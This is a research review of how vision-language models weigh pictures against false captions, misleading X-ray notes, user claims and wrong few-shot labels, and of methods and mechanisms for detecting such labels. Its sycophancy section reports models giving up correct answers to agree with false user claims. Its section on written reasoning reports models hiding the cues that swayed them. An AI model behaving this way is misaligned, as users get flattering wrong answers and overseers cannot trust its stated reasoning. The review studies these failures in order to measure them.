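A series of mislabelled examples can amount to a new rule, so a model that follows it isn't clearly making a mistake. One picture with one false statement is hard to interpret as a new rule. If a prompt contains a photo of a cat, the caption "This is a photo of a dog" and the question "What is in the photo?", the right answer is "cat". Such tests measure how far text can override the image in a model's answer.

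A picture can also conflict with what the model learned in training, as a photo of a blue strawberry does. No text in that prompt is false, and the competing answer, "red", comes from the model's weights. With the tabby labelled "dog", the picture and the model's knowledge of cats both favour "cat", and only the text favours "dog". Experiments with false text are therefore more relevant to wrong labels.

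### False captions and descriptions

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures from five labelled datasets with false captions. For each picture, they drew a false label at random from the other categories and put it in a caption such as "This is an image of a deer." They asked the model to name either what the picture showed or what the caption mentioned, choosing from five options that included both answers. They tested LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, each with about seven billion parameters.

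When the picture and caption disagreed, almost every model did worse than when it had only one of them, and most errors were the answer from the wrong source. The models differed in which source they favoured. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy on questions about the caption, so the picture interfered with their reading of a short sentence. Qwen2.5-VL's results depended on which pictures were used. The table gives its accuracy in percent when the picture and caption disagreed.

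| Collection | Questions about the picture | Questions about the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (objects) | 91.7 | 86.0 |
| ImageNet100 (objects) | 88.3 | 86.6 |
| CUB-Color (colours of birds) | 59.4 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 31.4 | 98.4 |

Rostami found the same model 96% accurate on a four-way CIFAR task without examples, even though CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide and high, which could have left it unsure. The two tests differ in format, but the gap suggests that the captions often overrode pictures the model could have recognised.

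In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with longer texts. GPT-4o wrote two descriptions for each picture, one supporting the right answer to a question and one supporting a wrong answer. The prompt included a warning that the text might contain errors. The table compares accuracy, in percent, with no description and with the false one.

| Model | Photos (VQAv2) | Documents (DocVQA) | Maths with figures (MathVista) |
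|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 → 68.2 | 87.0 → 84.6 | 56.3 → 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 → 70.8 | 85.0 → 73.6 | 58.9 → 41.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 → 50.8 | 90.5 → 57.5 | 55.4 → 28.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 → 42.9 | 64.0 → 15.1 | 34.0 → 21.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 → 28.7 | 53.6 → 10.0 | 35.8 → 19.7 |

Deng and colleagues also examined the questions that a model answered differently when given only the picture than when given only the text. Among the replies that matched one of those two answers, they measured the share that matched the text. On questions about photos, this share was 86% for the smallest LLaVA-NeXT, 68% for the largest, 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet. The share can understate the loss of accuracy because it leaves out replies that match neither answer. For Qwen2-VL-7B it was only 29%, but the model still lost 35 points of accuracy.

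### Which source the model reads more easily

Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o followed the false text least on documents and most on maths, where they were also least accurate without the false text. Deng and colleagues measured how certain a model was of its answer when it had only the picture or only the text. Models tended to follow the picture when they were certain of their answer from the picture and uncertain of their answer from the text, and to follow the text when the reverse was true.

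Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, found a related pattern with problems that a model could solve from either text or a picture, such as finding a polynomial's roots from its equation or its plotted curve. Models favoured the text on simple problems and shifted towards the picture as problems got harder. The balance ranged from 74.4 points in favour of text to 56.8 in favour of pictures, depending on the task and model. Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?*, a summary of the same work, gives the example of judging whether two points in a network are connected. Models relied on the written description when the network had fewer than ten links, and almost entirely on the drawing when it had 32 or more. A long list of links is hard to follow in writing. If that explains the shift, labels, which are short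 and easy to read, should have the most influence when the picture is hard.

Simple instructions do little to change whether a model follows the text or the image. In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing "Please focus on the text" with "Please focus on the image" lowered the share of replies that matched the text from 16.8% to 14.2%. Training worked better. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 items, some with true text and others with false or irrelevant text, and its accuracy with false descriptions of photos rose from 28.7% to 71.3%. Its accuracy with true descriptions fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, so the model had also become slightly less likely to use correct text.

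### False claims by the user

When a false statement comes from the user, rather than from a caption with no obvious author, a model may also give way because training has rewarded agreement, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models that reason in writing before they answer. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly on its own, then asked those again with a false claim added. They worded the claim in five ways, from the bare "The answer is X" to appeals to expertise or to other people's agreement. In a second version of the test, the user made the claim only after the model had answered.

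The table gives the percentage of these questions on which the model accepted the claim. The first four columns cover claims made together with the question.

| Model | "The answer is X" | "I am absolutely convinced…" | "As an expert…" | Average of all five wordings | Average, claim after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 66.8 | 53.3 | 65.4 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78.9 | 17.9 | 51.0 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
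| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4 | 14.4 | 52.3 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 52.7 | 24.7 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 30.8 | 9.7 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 23.6 |

When the claim came with the question, the bare statement "The answer is X" was the most effective wording for every model except Mistral Small 4. Changing it to "It's X" weakened the effect in a smaller follow-up test, but bare statements were still more effective on average across four phrasings. One possible reason is that "I am convinced" marks the claim as an opinion, whereas "The answer is X" could be part of the task itself, like an entry in an answer key. Example labels are also bare statements.

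The subject mattered as much as the wording. When the question included the claim, the models followed it on about 63% of yes/no questions about pathology images, compared with about 15% of questions about stereotypes. Without any claim, they answered 53 to 66% of the 150 pathology questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the correct answers they abandoned were therefore probably lucky guesses.

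Written reasoning did not protect the models, because it usually changed along with the answer. Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had followed a false claim in all five wordings, and restored the model's earlier, correct reasoning while keeping the picture and the claim in the prompt. This made 79.2% of the answers correct again on maths problems but only 31.4% on pathology images, perhaps because a yes/no judgment about what an image shows involves little reasoning to restore.

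Rabby (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, found that when a user disputed a moral judgment about a picture, open models gave way in 33.5 to 42.9% of cases on average and commercial models in 7.3 to 16.4%. Such percentages depend heavily on the set-up. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares eleven leading models, without pictures, and finds that how they rank when the user states an opposing opinion is almost unrelated to how they rank when the user only challenges the answer. The effects are several times larger on questions where a model is close to undecided, but questions that the model answers with certainty still account for about half of the total effect in the most affected models.

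### Misleading notes on chest X-rays

Radiologists normally read an X-ray together with notes and earlier reports, some of which may be wrong. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested how such errors affect ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, using 240 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the true finding, chose a plausible false one, and rewrote the accompanying texts to suggest the false finding. Other versions used misleading pictures instead, adding another patient's X-ray or an arrow pointing to the wrong place. The model answered with a single letter, choosing from twelve findings.

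The table covers only X-rays that a model had read correctly by themselves, and averages over the ten models.

| Misleading addition | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of these that matched the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note on this X-ray | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Report from an earlier examination | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Stated reason for the examination | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Arrow pointing to the wrong place | 61.7% | 16.5% |
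| X-ray of another patient | 35.7% | 18.0% |

If the new errors had spread evenly over the eleven wrong findings, about 9% would have matched the suggestion. With misleading pictures the share was only slightly higher, so the pictures mostly caused errors without steering the models towards the suggested finding, as misleading text did. Part of the difference may arise because the models could not recognise the false finding in the other patient's X-ray, which Lee and colleagues did not test.

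These models were poor at reading X-rays even without any additions. GPT-5.5 scored 30.4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 28.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 21.2%, while Llama-3.2-11B scored 8.3%, no better than guessing among the twelve options. But lucky guesses can't explain the whole effect of the misleading notes. GPT-5.5 was right on 73 of the 240 X-rays. If it knew some findings and guessed evenly on the rest, about 15 of those answers were lucky, yet the misleading notes overturned 56 of the 73 in a repeat run. The models were also unstable in general, since even accurate additions turned an average of 28.8% of correct answers into wrong ones, though the figure for accurate preliminary notes was 13.3%.

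Telling GPT-5.5 to prefer the picture when the text disagreed with it reduced its losses from 56 to 30 of the 73. Saying only that the picture was the primary evidence made no clear difference. All three commercial models ran with minimal reasoning. More reasoning might have helped, although the reasoning models that Islam and colleagues tested also often followed the text.

### Pictures that contradict remembered knowledge

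Models follow the picture much more often when the prompt contains no false text. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, started with 500 pictures of implausible scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence for each one, here "The wolf is howling at the", which common sense would complete with "moon". They kept the cases, over 430 per model, in which the model preferred the commonsense word when given only the sentence. With the picture added, LLaVA-NeXT-7B still preferred that word in only 27% of cases, and Gemma3-12B in 24%. Following the picture is reasonable here, since "sun" is the right word if the sentence describes the picture.

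In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models (3 to 10 billion weights) pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour. They asked either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour it usually is, so each question had a clear right answer. On the first question, the models were at most 7.3 points less accurate than with normally coloured objects. On the second, accuracy fell from 92–96% to 18–56% because the models often named the colour in the picture. For example, a model shown a blue strawberry can answer "blue" even when asked what colour strawberries usually are.

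This seems to contradict Vo and colleagues' result with the five-legged puma, where commercial models mostly gave the usual number of legs. The difference may be due to how easy the feature is to see. Colour is obvious at a glance, whereas a model has to count legs and can easily default to the usual number. That would match the results with false text, where models also tended to follow the source they could read more easily.

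### Attention heads that favour one source

Each layer of these models has several attention mechanisms, called attention heads, that run in parallel. Researchers can strengthen, weaken or remove a single head and see how the model's answers change.

Hua and colleagues first tested whether the four models represented the mismatch internally. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal state whether picture and caption agreed. On Pascal VOC, the probe was close to 100% accurate in the last layers. The models still made errors, so a model can encode a mismatch without that information determining its answer. The way the internal states clustered was a better predictor. When states with the same picture category clustered more tightly than states with the same caption category, the model usually answered from the picture. Across models, datasets and questions,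 this difference in clustering had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' accuracy.

Hua and colleagues then multiplied the output of individual attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL by ten. Strengthening one head made the model favour the picture even when the question was about the caption. This raised accuracy on questions about CIFAR-10 pictures from 34.5% to 47.5% but lowered accuracy on questions about Pascal VOC captions from 86.0% to 55.0%. Strengthening another head made the model favour the caption even when the question was about the picture. A third kind, which they call "router heads", promotes whichever source the question is about. Strengthening one of these raised accuracy on Pascal VOC for questions about both pictures and captions, but lowered accuracy on questions about bird-colour captions by 4.9 points.

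When a picture conflicts with what a model remembers, the answer also depends on a small number of attention heads. Ortu and colleagues selected 20 heads that favoured the picture and 20 that favoured common sense. Adjusting how much these heads attended to the picture and the text either raised LLaVA-NeXT's share of commonsense answers from 27% to 74% or lowered it to 16%. Doing the same to 100 random heads changed little.

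Lietzow and colleagues identified between 2.5 and 4.8% of the attention heads in each model as influential. When they switched off those that promoted the answer a question called for, 68 to 96% of answers from memory changed to the colour in the picture, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of answers from the picture changed to the remembered colour. They conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and need additional mechanisms to answer from memory. The difference may partly reflect the wording of the two questions, since the picture stayed the same. When they selected heads by changing the picture instead, switching them off changed up to 40.6% of the answers based on the picture.

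Only Hua and colleagues studied heads that affect whether the model follows a picture or text in the prompt, so the heads they studied are more likely to be involved when an example label is wrong. All three groups made their changes at the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer, rather than at an earlier label.

### From a false statement to a wrong example label

A false statement about the query image gives the model an answer to copy, whereas a wrong example label describes a different picture. If an example labels a tabby "dog" and the query shows a black cat, a model that answers "dog" must either be repeating a word that was not offered as an answer to this question or inferring that animals like the tabby count as dogs.

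This extra step seems to make a large difference. On VQAv2, swapping the answers of 32 examples lowered OpenFlamingo's score by less than two points, while a single false description of the query's picture lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's by 51 points. The models and formats differ, but how often models give way to a user's claim can't be used to estimate how often they follow wrong labels.

The earlier reports in the X-ray test are more like mislabelled examples, because they describe a previous examination and not the current picture. They still overturned 61% of correct answers. However, a patient's earlier illness is evidence about their present condition, whereas the tabby's label is evidence only of how to use the word "dog", not of what the black cat is.

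Wrong labels in a few-shot prompt could be more harmful than a single false statement, because there can be many of them and they come before the query's picture. Deng and colleagues found that one model, Phi3.5, relied more on text when the text came before the picture.

An experimenter could connect the two cases by moving the false word "dog" further from the query over four prompts. The first would claim that the black cat is a dog. The second, third and fourth would instead use "dog" to label an example showing an identical photo of that cat, the tabby and a truck, respectively. A model that copies the word regardless of the pictures would err equally often on all four. A model that uses the example's picture to decide where the label applies should err less often as that picture looks less like the query. A model that checks labels might accept the claim in the first prompt, but it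 should answer "cat" in the other three.

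## Whether models can detect wrong labels, and whether they do so unasked

A model may be able to tell that a photo of a tabby labelled "dog" doesn't show a dog, yet never check that label against the photo when naming a black cat. It could also spot the mistake and say nothing, or point it out and then copy the label anyway. We therefore need separate evidence on whether models can judge a label when asked, whether they mention a mismatch unasked, and whether they give the mislabelled example less weight when they answer. Researchers have often tested the first, because people who build image collections want to find mistakes cheaply, but evidence on what models do unasked is thin and mostly indirect.

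### Asking a model whether a label is wrong

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, use one multimodal model to label pictures and a second to look for mistakes:

1. GPT-4o looks at a picture, reasons in writing and picks a label from a list.
2. A critic, which can be GPT-4o again or another model, receives the picture, the list and the chosen label. It reasons in writing and then gives the probability that the label is wrong, to three decimal places.
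3. People review the labels with the highest probabilities, as many as the budget allows.

To count hits and false alarms, Lin and colleagues flagged as many labels as GPT-4o got wrong, so a perfect critic would have flagged every wrong label and no correct ones. The table shows the share of wrong labels that the critics caught, calculated from the reported counts. Flagging labels at random would catch a share about equal to the error rate in the second column.

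| Collection | Labels that were wrong | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the best other critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday categories) | 11.5% | 51% | 53% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 21.8% | 51% | 53% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 9.6% | 24% | 34% |
| VQA-RAD (yes/no questions on radiology images) | 30.2% | 57% | 60% |

The critics did far better than chance but missed about half of the errors, and a larger share on car models. These errors were hard to catch because GPT-4o had made them after seeing the images. A random mistake, such as "dog" on a clear photo of a tabby, should be easier to catch. The critics date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably catch more.

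False alarms matter as much as misses. On VQA-RAD, GPT-4o flagged 123 of about 657 correct labels (19%). With these error rates, a model checking eight examples, one of them mislabelled, would discard on average 0.57 wrong labels and 1.3 correct ones.

Written reasoning helped the critics more consistently than it helped the models that chose the labels. Lin and colleagues suppose that finding an error requires explicit justification, whereas labelling relies more on direct recognition. If they are right, a model that answers a few-shot prompt without written reasoning will probably struggle to catch a wrong label.

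### Inferring a mismatch from unstable answers

In *NoiseGPT*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) study how a model's output changes when they damage the picture. They use MMICL, a multimodal model built for prompts with several pictures.

1. They show MMICL one picture with a matching statement marked "True" and one with a mismatched statement marked "False". Then they show the picture in question and ask whether it is, say, a photo of a cat.
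2. They record $q$, the probability the model gives to the label being true.
3. They replace about half of the picture's visual tokens with tokens from other pictures and record the probability again. They do this ten times.
4. They compute a score from the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ten new probabilities:

$$d = \frac{q - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the label fits, the damage removes evidence for it, so the probability falls and the score is high. If the label doesn't fit, the probability moves up or down unpredictably and the score tends to be lower. A label counts as wrong if its score is below a chosen threshold.

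Wang, Huang and colleagues measure accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. They report 0.83 to 0.85 on versions of CIFAR-10 with mistakes made by real annotators, and 0.79 on a similar version of CIFAR-100. Accuracy was higher when they assigned the wrong labels at random, reaching 0.89 on WebVision, a collection of web pictures, and 0.93 on ImageNet. People's mistakes may be harder to catch because they are more plausible than random ones, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

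Every prompt in this procedure ends with "True or False?", so instability is not evidence that models notice wrong labels unasked. To study unasked detection, the researchers would have to damage an example's picture in an ordinary few-shot prompt and see how the answer to the query changes.

### Repairing labels

A similar prompt can correct labels. *Machine Vision Therapy* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the output of CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with category names. Suppose CLIP labels a picture "cat" and often confuses cats with foxes. The prompt then shows a cat with the statement that it is a cat, marked "True", and a fox with the same statement, marked "False". The multimodal model judges whether the picture CLIP labelled shows a cat. If the combined confidence of the two models is low, the multimodal model tests the other likely categories in the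 same way, and the category with the highest probability of "True" becomes the label.

Neither example is mislabelled, because the prompt marks the mismatch as false. The method therefore shows what a model can do with a mismatch that someone has pointed out. On ImageNet pictures taken from unusual viewpoints, it raised accuracy from CLIP's 51.8% to 62.1%, while asking the multimodal model to name the object directly gave 56.2%. On handwritten digits, it lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 53.0%. With Otter in place of MMICL, accuracy on the unusual viewpoints was 51.9%, almost the same as CLIP's. A model can't reliably correct labels for pictures that it classifies less accurately than the source of those labels.

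Correcting labels can lower a classifier's accuracy even when it removes most of the errors. *NoiseGPT* takes three candidate labels from CLIP and keeps the one with the best score. On CIFAR-10 with 90% of the labels wrong, this left 24.4% wrong, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the data rose from 68.7% to 91.5%. With 20% of the labels wrong, it left 7.4% wrong, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 89.2%. Perhaps the remaining errors were mostly confusions between similar categories, which could mislead a classifier more than random errors do.

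In *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Son and colleagues correct the labels in a few-shot prompt, though only in text. They took a clean tenth of the training data, added wrong labels, and fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model to read ten examples and write out ten corrected labels. A larger model then receives the corrected prompt. This raised Llama-2-7B's average accuracy across different error rates from 72.0% to 77.2% in recognising paraphrases, from 63.7% to 70.2% in spotting hate speech, and from 47.2% to 49.5% in rating sentiment on a five-step scale.

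The repair lowered the accuracy of the sentiment labels from 90% to 67.3% when one in ten was wrong beforehand, but raised it from 50% to 62.4% when half were wrong. It may still have helped on average because its errors were small, such as "good" for "great", whereas a random error can put "terrible" on a glowing review. If so, the size of the label errors matters as well as their number.

Repairing the examples together also helped. On paraphrases with half of the labels wrong, GPT-Neo scored 76.2% when the small model repaired all ten examples at once and 72.1% when it repaired them two at a time. Joint repair should matter most for invented names such as "dax", where the evidence against a wrong label is in the other examples. *ACT* shows the critic no other examples. *NoiseGPT* shows a correctly labelled picture of the same category, but it requires a small set of trusted examples.

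### Examples with no trusted labels

Garosi, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers*, start with 16 unlabelled pictures. The model first labels each picture, then relabels each one over several rounds, using the other 15 pictures and their current labels as examples. The 16 pictures and their final labels then serve as examples for the query.

The table shows results for pets, food and flowers. Another language model judged whether each answer contained the right name. "True labels" means 16 randomly chosen pictures labelled by people.

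| Model | No examples | True labels | Model's own labels, first round | Model's own labels, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.0% | 31.7% | 53.1% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.8% | 70.6% | 63.8% | 86.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 40.4% | 21.0% | 20.3% | 55.1% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 50.7% | 25.2% | 43.1% | 88.1% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 37.7% | 31.3% | 37.7% | 79.1% |

The models' own first-round labels lowered four of the five scores. Mistakes in those labels can't be the whole cause, because true labels lowered all five scores, and for three of the models they lowered the score more than the model's own labels did.

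The gains from refinement are probably smaller than they look. The refined method often produces a comma-separated list of names, which gives the judging model more chances to find the right one. Phi-3.5-Vision scored 99.6% on specific models of car and aircraft, but the similarity of its answers to the true names rose only from 29.5 to 33.0 on a 100-point scale. On pets, food and flowers, Qwen2-VL's similarity score rose from 39.2 to 61.1, so at least some of the improvement there is real.

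In this procedure, the model names each picture afresh without seeing the old label. It never judges a label, so a mistake can disappear without being detected. Garosi and colleagues also warn that the labels may converge on an interpretation that is consistent but wrong for the task.

### Correct labels that a checking model would reject

Zhao and Yu (2026), in *The Value of Being Wrong*, collect pictures that a model has misnamed and use them as examples. They store each picture with its true answer and the model's mistaken one. For a new query, the model first answers without examples. The method then finds stored pictures whose mistaken answers resemble the one the model just gave, and adds them to the prompt as "tricky examples". The prompt always shows each example's true answer, so it contains no wrong labels.

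On OK-VQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.2% with examples that resembled the query. Its score rose to 47.8% when Zhao and Yu added matching past mistakes, but was 42.9% when they added random ones. On a collection of 200 bird species, matching mistakes raised its accuracy from 81.2% to 82.6%.

The bird pictures also show that a model checking labels against its own answers could reject correct ones. Without examples, the model misnamed 4,881 of the 5,994 labelled pictures. If it had trusted only labels that matched its answers, it would have rejected 81% of them, although all counted as correct. Zhao and Yu in effect tested this kind of filtering by drawing examples only from pictures the model had named correctly. The model scored 46.1%, compared with 82.2% when examples came from the whole collection, largely because the restriction left 77 species without examples.

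A model might reject fewer labels if it only had to judge whether a given name was plausible, since it may accept a species it would not have named unprompted. But examples are most useful for categories the model identifies poorly on its own, where its disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong. For species with enough pictures that the model had named correctly and enough that it had misnamed, the correctly named ones worked better as examples, at 92.4% against 83.3%. So a filter based on the model's own answers does least harm on categories the model already identifies well.

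### Why success when asked doesn't prove checking

A model that can detect wrong labels when asked may not check for them unasked. A direct question specifies which picture to compare with which word, whereas an ordinary few-shot prompt gives no hint that any label is wrong. The largest Qwen3-VL model could probably have judged most labels on drawn shapes, yet shuffling the labels still lowered its accuracy sharply. This suggests that it didn't check them, unless it recognised them as random and imitated them.

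An experiment could test more directly whether models use this ability unasked. Researchers would first ask a model about each wrong label separately and record which ones it detects. They would then put the same labels into ordinary few-shot prompts, in new conversations that do not mention errors. If the model checks labels unasked, the ones it detected should do less harm than the ones it missed. Errors are easier to miss on unclear pictures, so the two groups of pictures will differ, and researchers would also need to run each prompt with the correct label for comparison.

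### Remarks about labels in written reasoning

No published test appears to measure whether reasoning models mention, without being asked, that an example's label doesn't match its picture. Models sometimes question labels, but o4-mini questioned correct labels on pictures of altered animals, so a model's objection doesn't guarantee that the label is wrong.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) ran the closest study with pictures, *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They asked models which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera, and added a cue that pointed to the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in another. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around one option, and others were in the picture, such as a thicker box around one object. When a model was right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one, GPT-4.1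 classified its reasoning as relying on the cue, mentioning but dismissing it, or leaving it out.

Most models almost never acknowledged that a cue had influenced them. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers did so much more often, but even they mentioned cues in the picture less often than cues in the text. In some runs, the prompt also included 25 examples in which the cue always marked the right answer, but models didn't mention the cue more often in those runs.

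None of those examples was mislabelled, and the ones with text cues had no pictures, so no label contradicted an image. A label that clashes with its picture may also be more noticeable than a thick box. Still, if models often leave out a visual detail that changed their answer, their written reasoning doesn't reliably show what they took from the pictures.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested a wrong example label, but only in text. They put a multiple-choice question with a wrong answer among the examples, then asked the same question again. To make this realistic, they stated in the prompt that some labels might be wrong. When a model switched from its usual answer to the wrong one, another model judged whether the reasoning openly described the example's influence, which required more than repeating the example. A reasoning version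 of Gemini 2.0 Flash described the influence in 49% of such cases, while the best model without reasoning training did so in 2%.

Chua and Evans's 49% covers only cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer. It isn't a detection rate, because it excludes cases in which the model spotted the bad label and rejected it. A model can also describe the label's influence without noticing an error, for instance by writing that it is following the example. The prompt warned about wrong labels, so any checking wasn't entirely unasked. In some cases where the model didn't mention the label, the label may not have influenced the answer, since small variations between runs or prompts alone changed 1 to 5% of answers.

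Reasoning can lead a model to repeat a mistake from an example. According to *From Harm to Help* (2025), text-only reasoning models often treat an example as equivalent to the query when the two share much of their wording, and copy its steps and sometimes its conclusion. A long discussion of an example is therefore not evidence that the model has checked it.

A model may also detect a mismatch without mentioning it. It may ignore a bad example without comment because the user asked about a different picture, or because the instructions call for a one-word answer. Hua and colleagues could tell almost perfectly from a model's internal state whether a picture and its caption agreed, even though the model still made errors. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that several multimodal reasoning models stayed accurate when the prompt contained a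 wrong caption or wrong reasoning, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether those models rejected the false text or never used it.

A model can detect a problem and still follow the wrong answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe one case in which a model wrote that the answer in a hint was spatially impossible, then gave that answer because it treated the hint as an instruction. They also found reasoning that led to the correct answer and then switched to the other option without mentioning the cue. A remark such as "this looks like a cat, not a dog" would show that a model had compared the label with the picture. Testing whether it then discounted the example would still require comparing its answers with and without that example in the prompt.

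## What happens inside a model as it reads an example's label

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it compared a label with its picture, but researchers can also examine its internal computations. A model processes its input in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called the internal state, for every token. To check a label, the model has to combine information about the picture and the word in those states, and the result has to affect the answer. Experiments with pictures show that models link correct labels to their pictures, but most of what we know about wrong labels comes from text-only models.

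### Attention from a label to its picture

Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, used odd-one-out puzzles. Each picture shows simple objects with one odd colour and one odd shape, such as a grey object among green ones and a star among circles. The model has to work out from the examples whether to name the odd colour or the odd shape. Wang and Li also wrote every puzzle out in words to compare text and pictures on the same problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

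| Model | Text, no examples | Text, four examples | Pictures, no examples | Pictures, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 88.4 | 45.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 | 80.5 | 43.6 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4 | 91.4 | 44.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0 | 89.7 | 48.0 | 78.8 |

Without examples, the models scored close to the 50% we would expect from a model that finds both odd features but has to guess which one to name. Every model improved with four examples, but they all then scored higher in text than with pictures. With pictures, models more often named the wrong kind of feature, and more often named the right kind but got the answer wrong.

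Wang and Li then measured which parts of an example's picture the model attended to as it processed the label. Attention was scattered in early layers, focused on the object that justified the label in middle layers, and spread out again in late layers, whether or not the model went on to answer the query correctly. They found the same pattern with 50 questions from MM-Vet, a more realistic set of visual questions. In the middle layers, the relevant regions of those pictures typically received three to nine times as much attention as the rest.

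So these models do draw on the relevant part of the picture when they process its label. But because all the labels were correct, the model may be looking for whatever the word names or for the odd item. In a correct example, "grey" names the grey object, which is also the answer to the puzzle. If the label were wrongly "green", a model looking for what the word names would find plenty of green objects and no contradiction. A model looking for the odd item would connect the grey object with the word "green" and could then detect the mistake.

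### Making attention uniform

A model may pay high attention to an object without using that information, so Wang and Li replaced the models' attention over picture tokens with uniform attention, which weights every part of a picture equally. The table gives accuracy in percent. Some of the four-example scores differ from those above because they come from another test set.

| Model | No examples | Four examples | Four examples, uniform attention |
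|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.6 | 78.5 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.6 | 72.9 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.0 | 78.6 | 0.0 |

The change removed most or all of the benefit of the examples. Wang and Li conclude that the benefit depends on the middle layers attending precisely to the relevant objects. However, the largest Gemma model scored zero after the change, compared with 48% with no examples, which suggests that the change did more general damage.

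The other three scores are also hard to interpret. The example labels are either all colours or all shapes, so their text alone shows which feature to name. A model that named one of the two colours but couldn't identify the odd one would be right about half of the time, as would a model that had learned nothing from the examples. Wang and Li do not say that they exempted the query's own picture from the change, and uniform attention over that picture would make the odd item hard to find. A cleaner test would alter only the attention from each example's label to its picture.

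### When the answer draws on the examples

The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt. Wang and Li found that this token paid almost no attention to the example labels, or to the objects that justified them, in the middle layers, but much more in later ones. In Gemma-3-12B on the MM-Vet questions, this attention was about ten times as high at layer 29 as in layers 10–20. By then, attention from the labels to their pictures had spread out again. Wang and Li conclude that models work out the rule in the middle layers but apply it only later, after their representation of it has become unreliable.

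The delay alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, because a label's internal state can retain what it took from the picture after attention shifts away from it. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a similar delay in Qwen3-4B, a text-only model that had to label sentences "foo" or "bar" according to their class, such as animals or food. With six examples per class, the model chose the right label 96% of the time. About twenty attention heads in layers 10 to 23 wrote the class of each example sentence into the state of its label, and about ninety heads in the upper layers retrieved the labels that matched the query. Wang and Li inferred from attention that the rule was lost, but did not test whether the label states still contained it.

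They did test their explanation with a fix, called Mapping-Guided Inference:

1. Find the layer in which attention from the example labels to their pictures is most concentrated.
2. Select the picture tokens that receive more than 1.5 times the average attention in that layer.
3. In later layers, multiply the query's attention to those tokens, by two in the puzzles and by six for questions about photographs.

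Across four models and four tasks, the gains ranged from 0 to 1.1 points. Three of the tasks had 290 queries each, so one more correct answer added 0.34 points. In six of the twelve comparisons on those tasks, the gain was a single answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 1.1 points on the odd-item puzzle, where it had scored about 25 points lower with pictures than with text. Either the late use of examples explains little of that gap, or this method does little to correct the late use.

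### How a model copies a label

A model can use an example without ever asking whether its label is true. Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, trained networks with only two layers, small enough to trace how they use examples. Their data were artificial lists of numbers that fell into classes. Each example had one item that stood for text, a matching item that stood for a picture, and a label. The trained networks answered in two steps:

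1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* copies information from each token to the next one. The state of each label then contains both the label and a trace of the item before it.
2. In the second layer, an *induction head* compares the query with these traces. It gives most of its attention to labels whose items resemble the query, and copies them into the answer.

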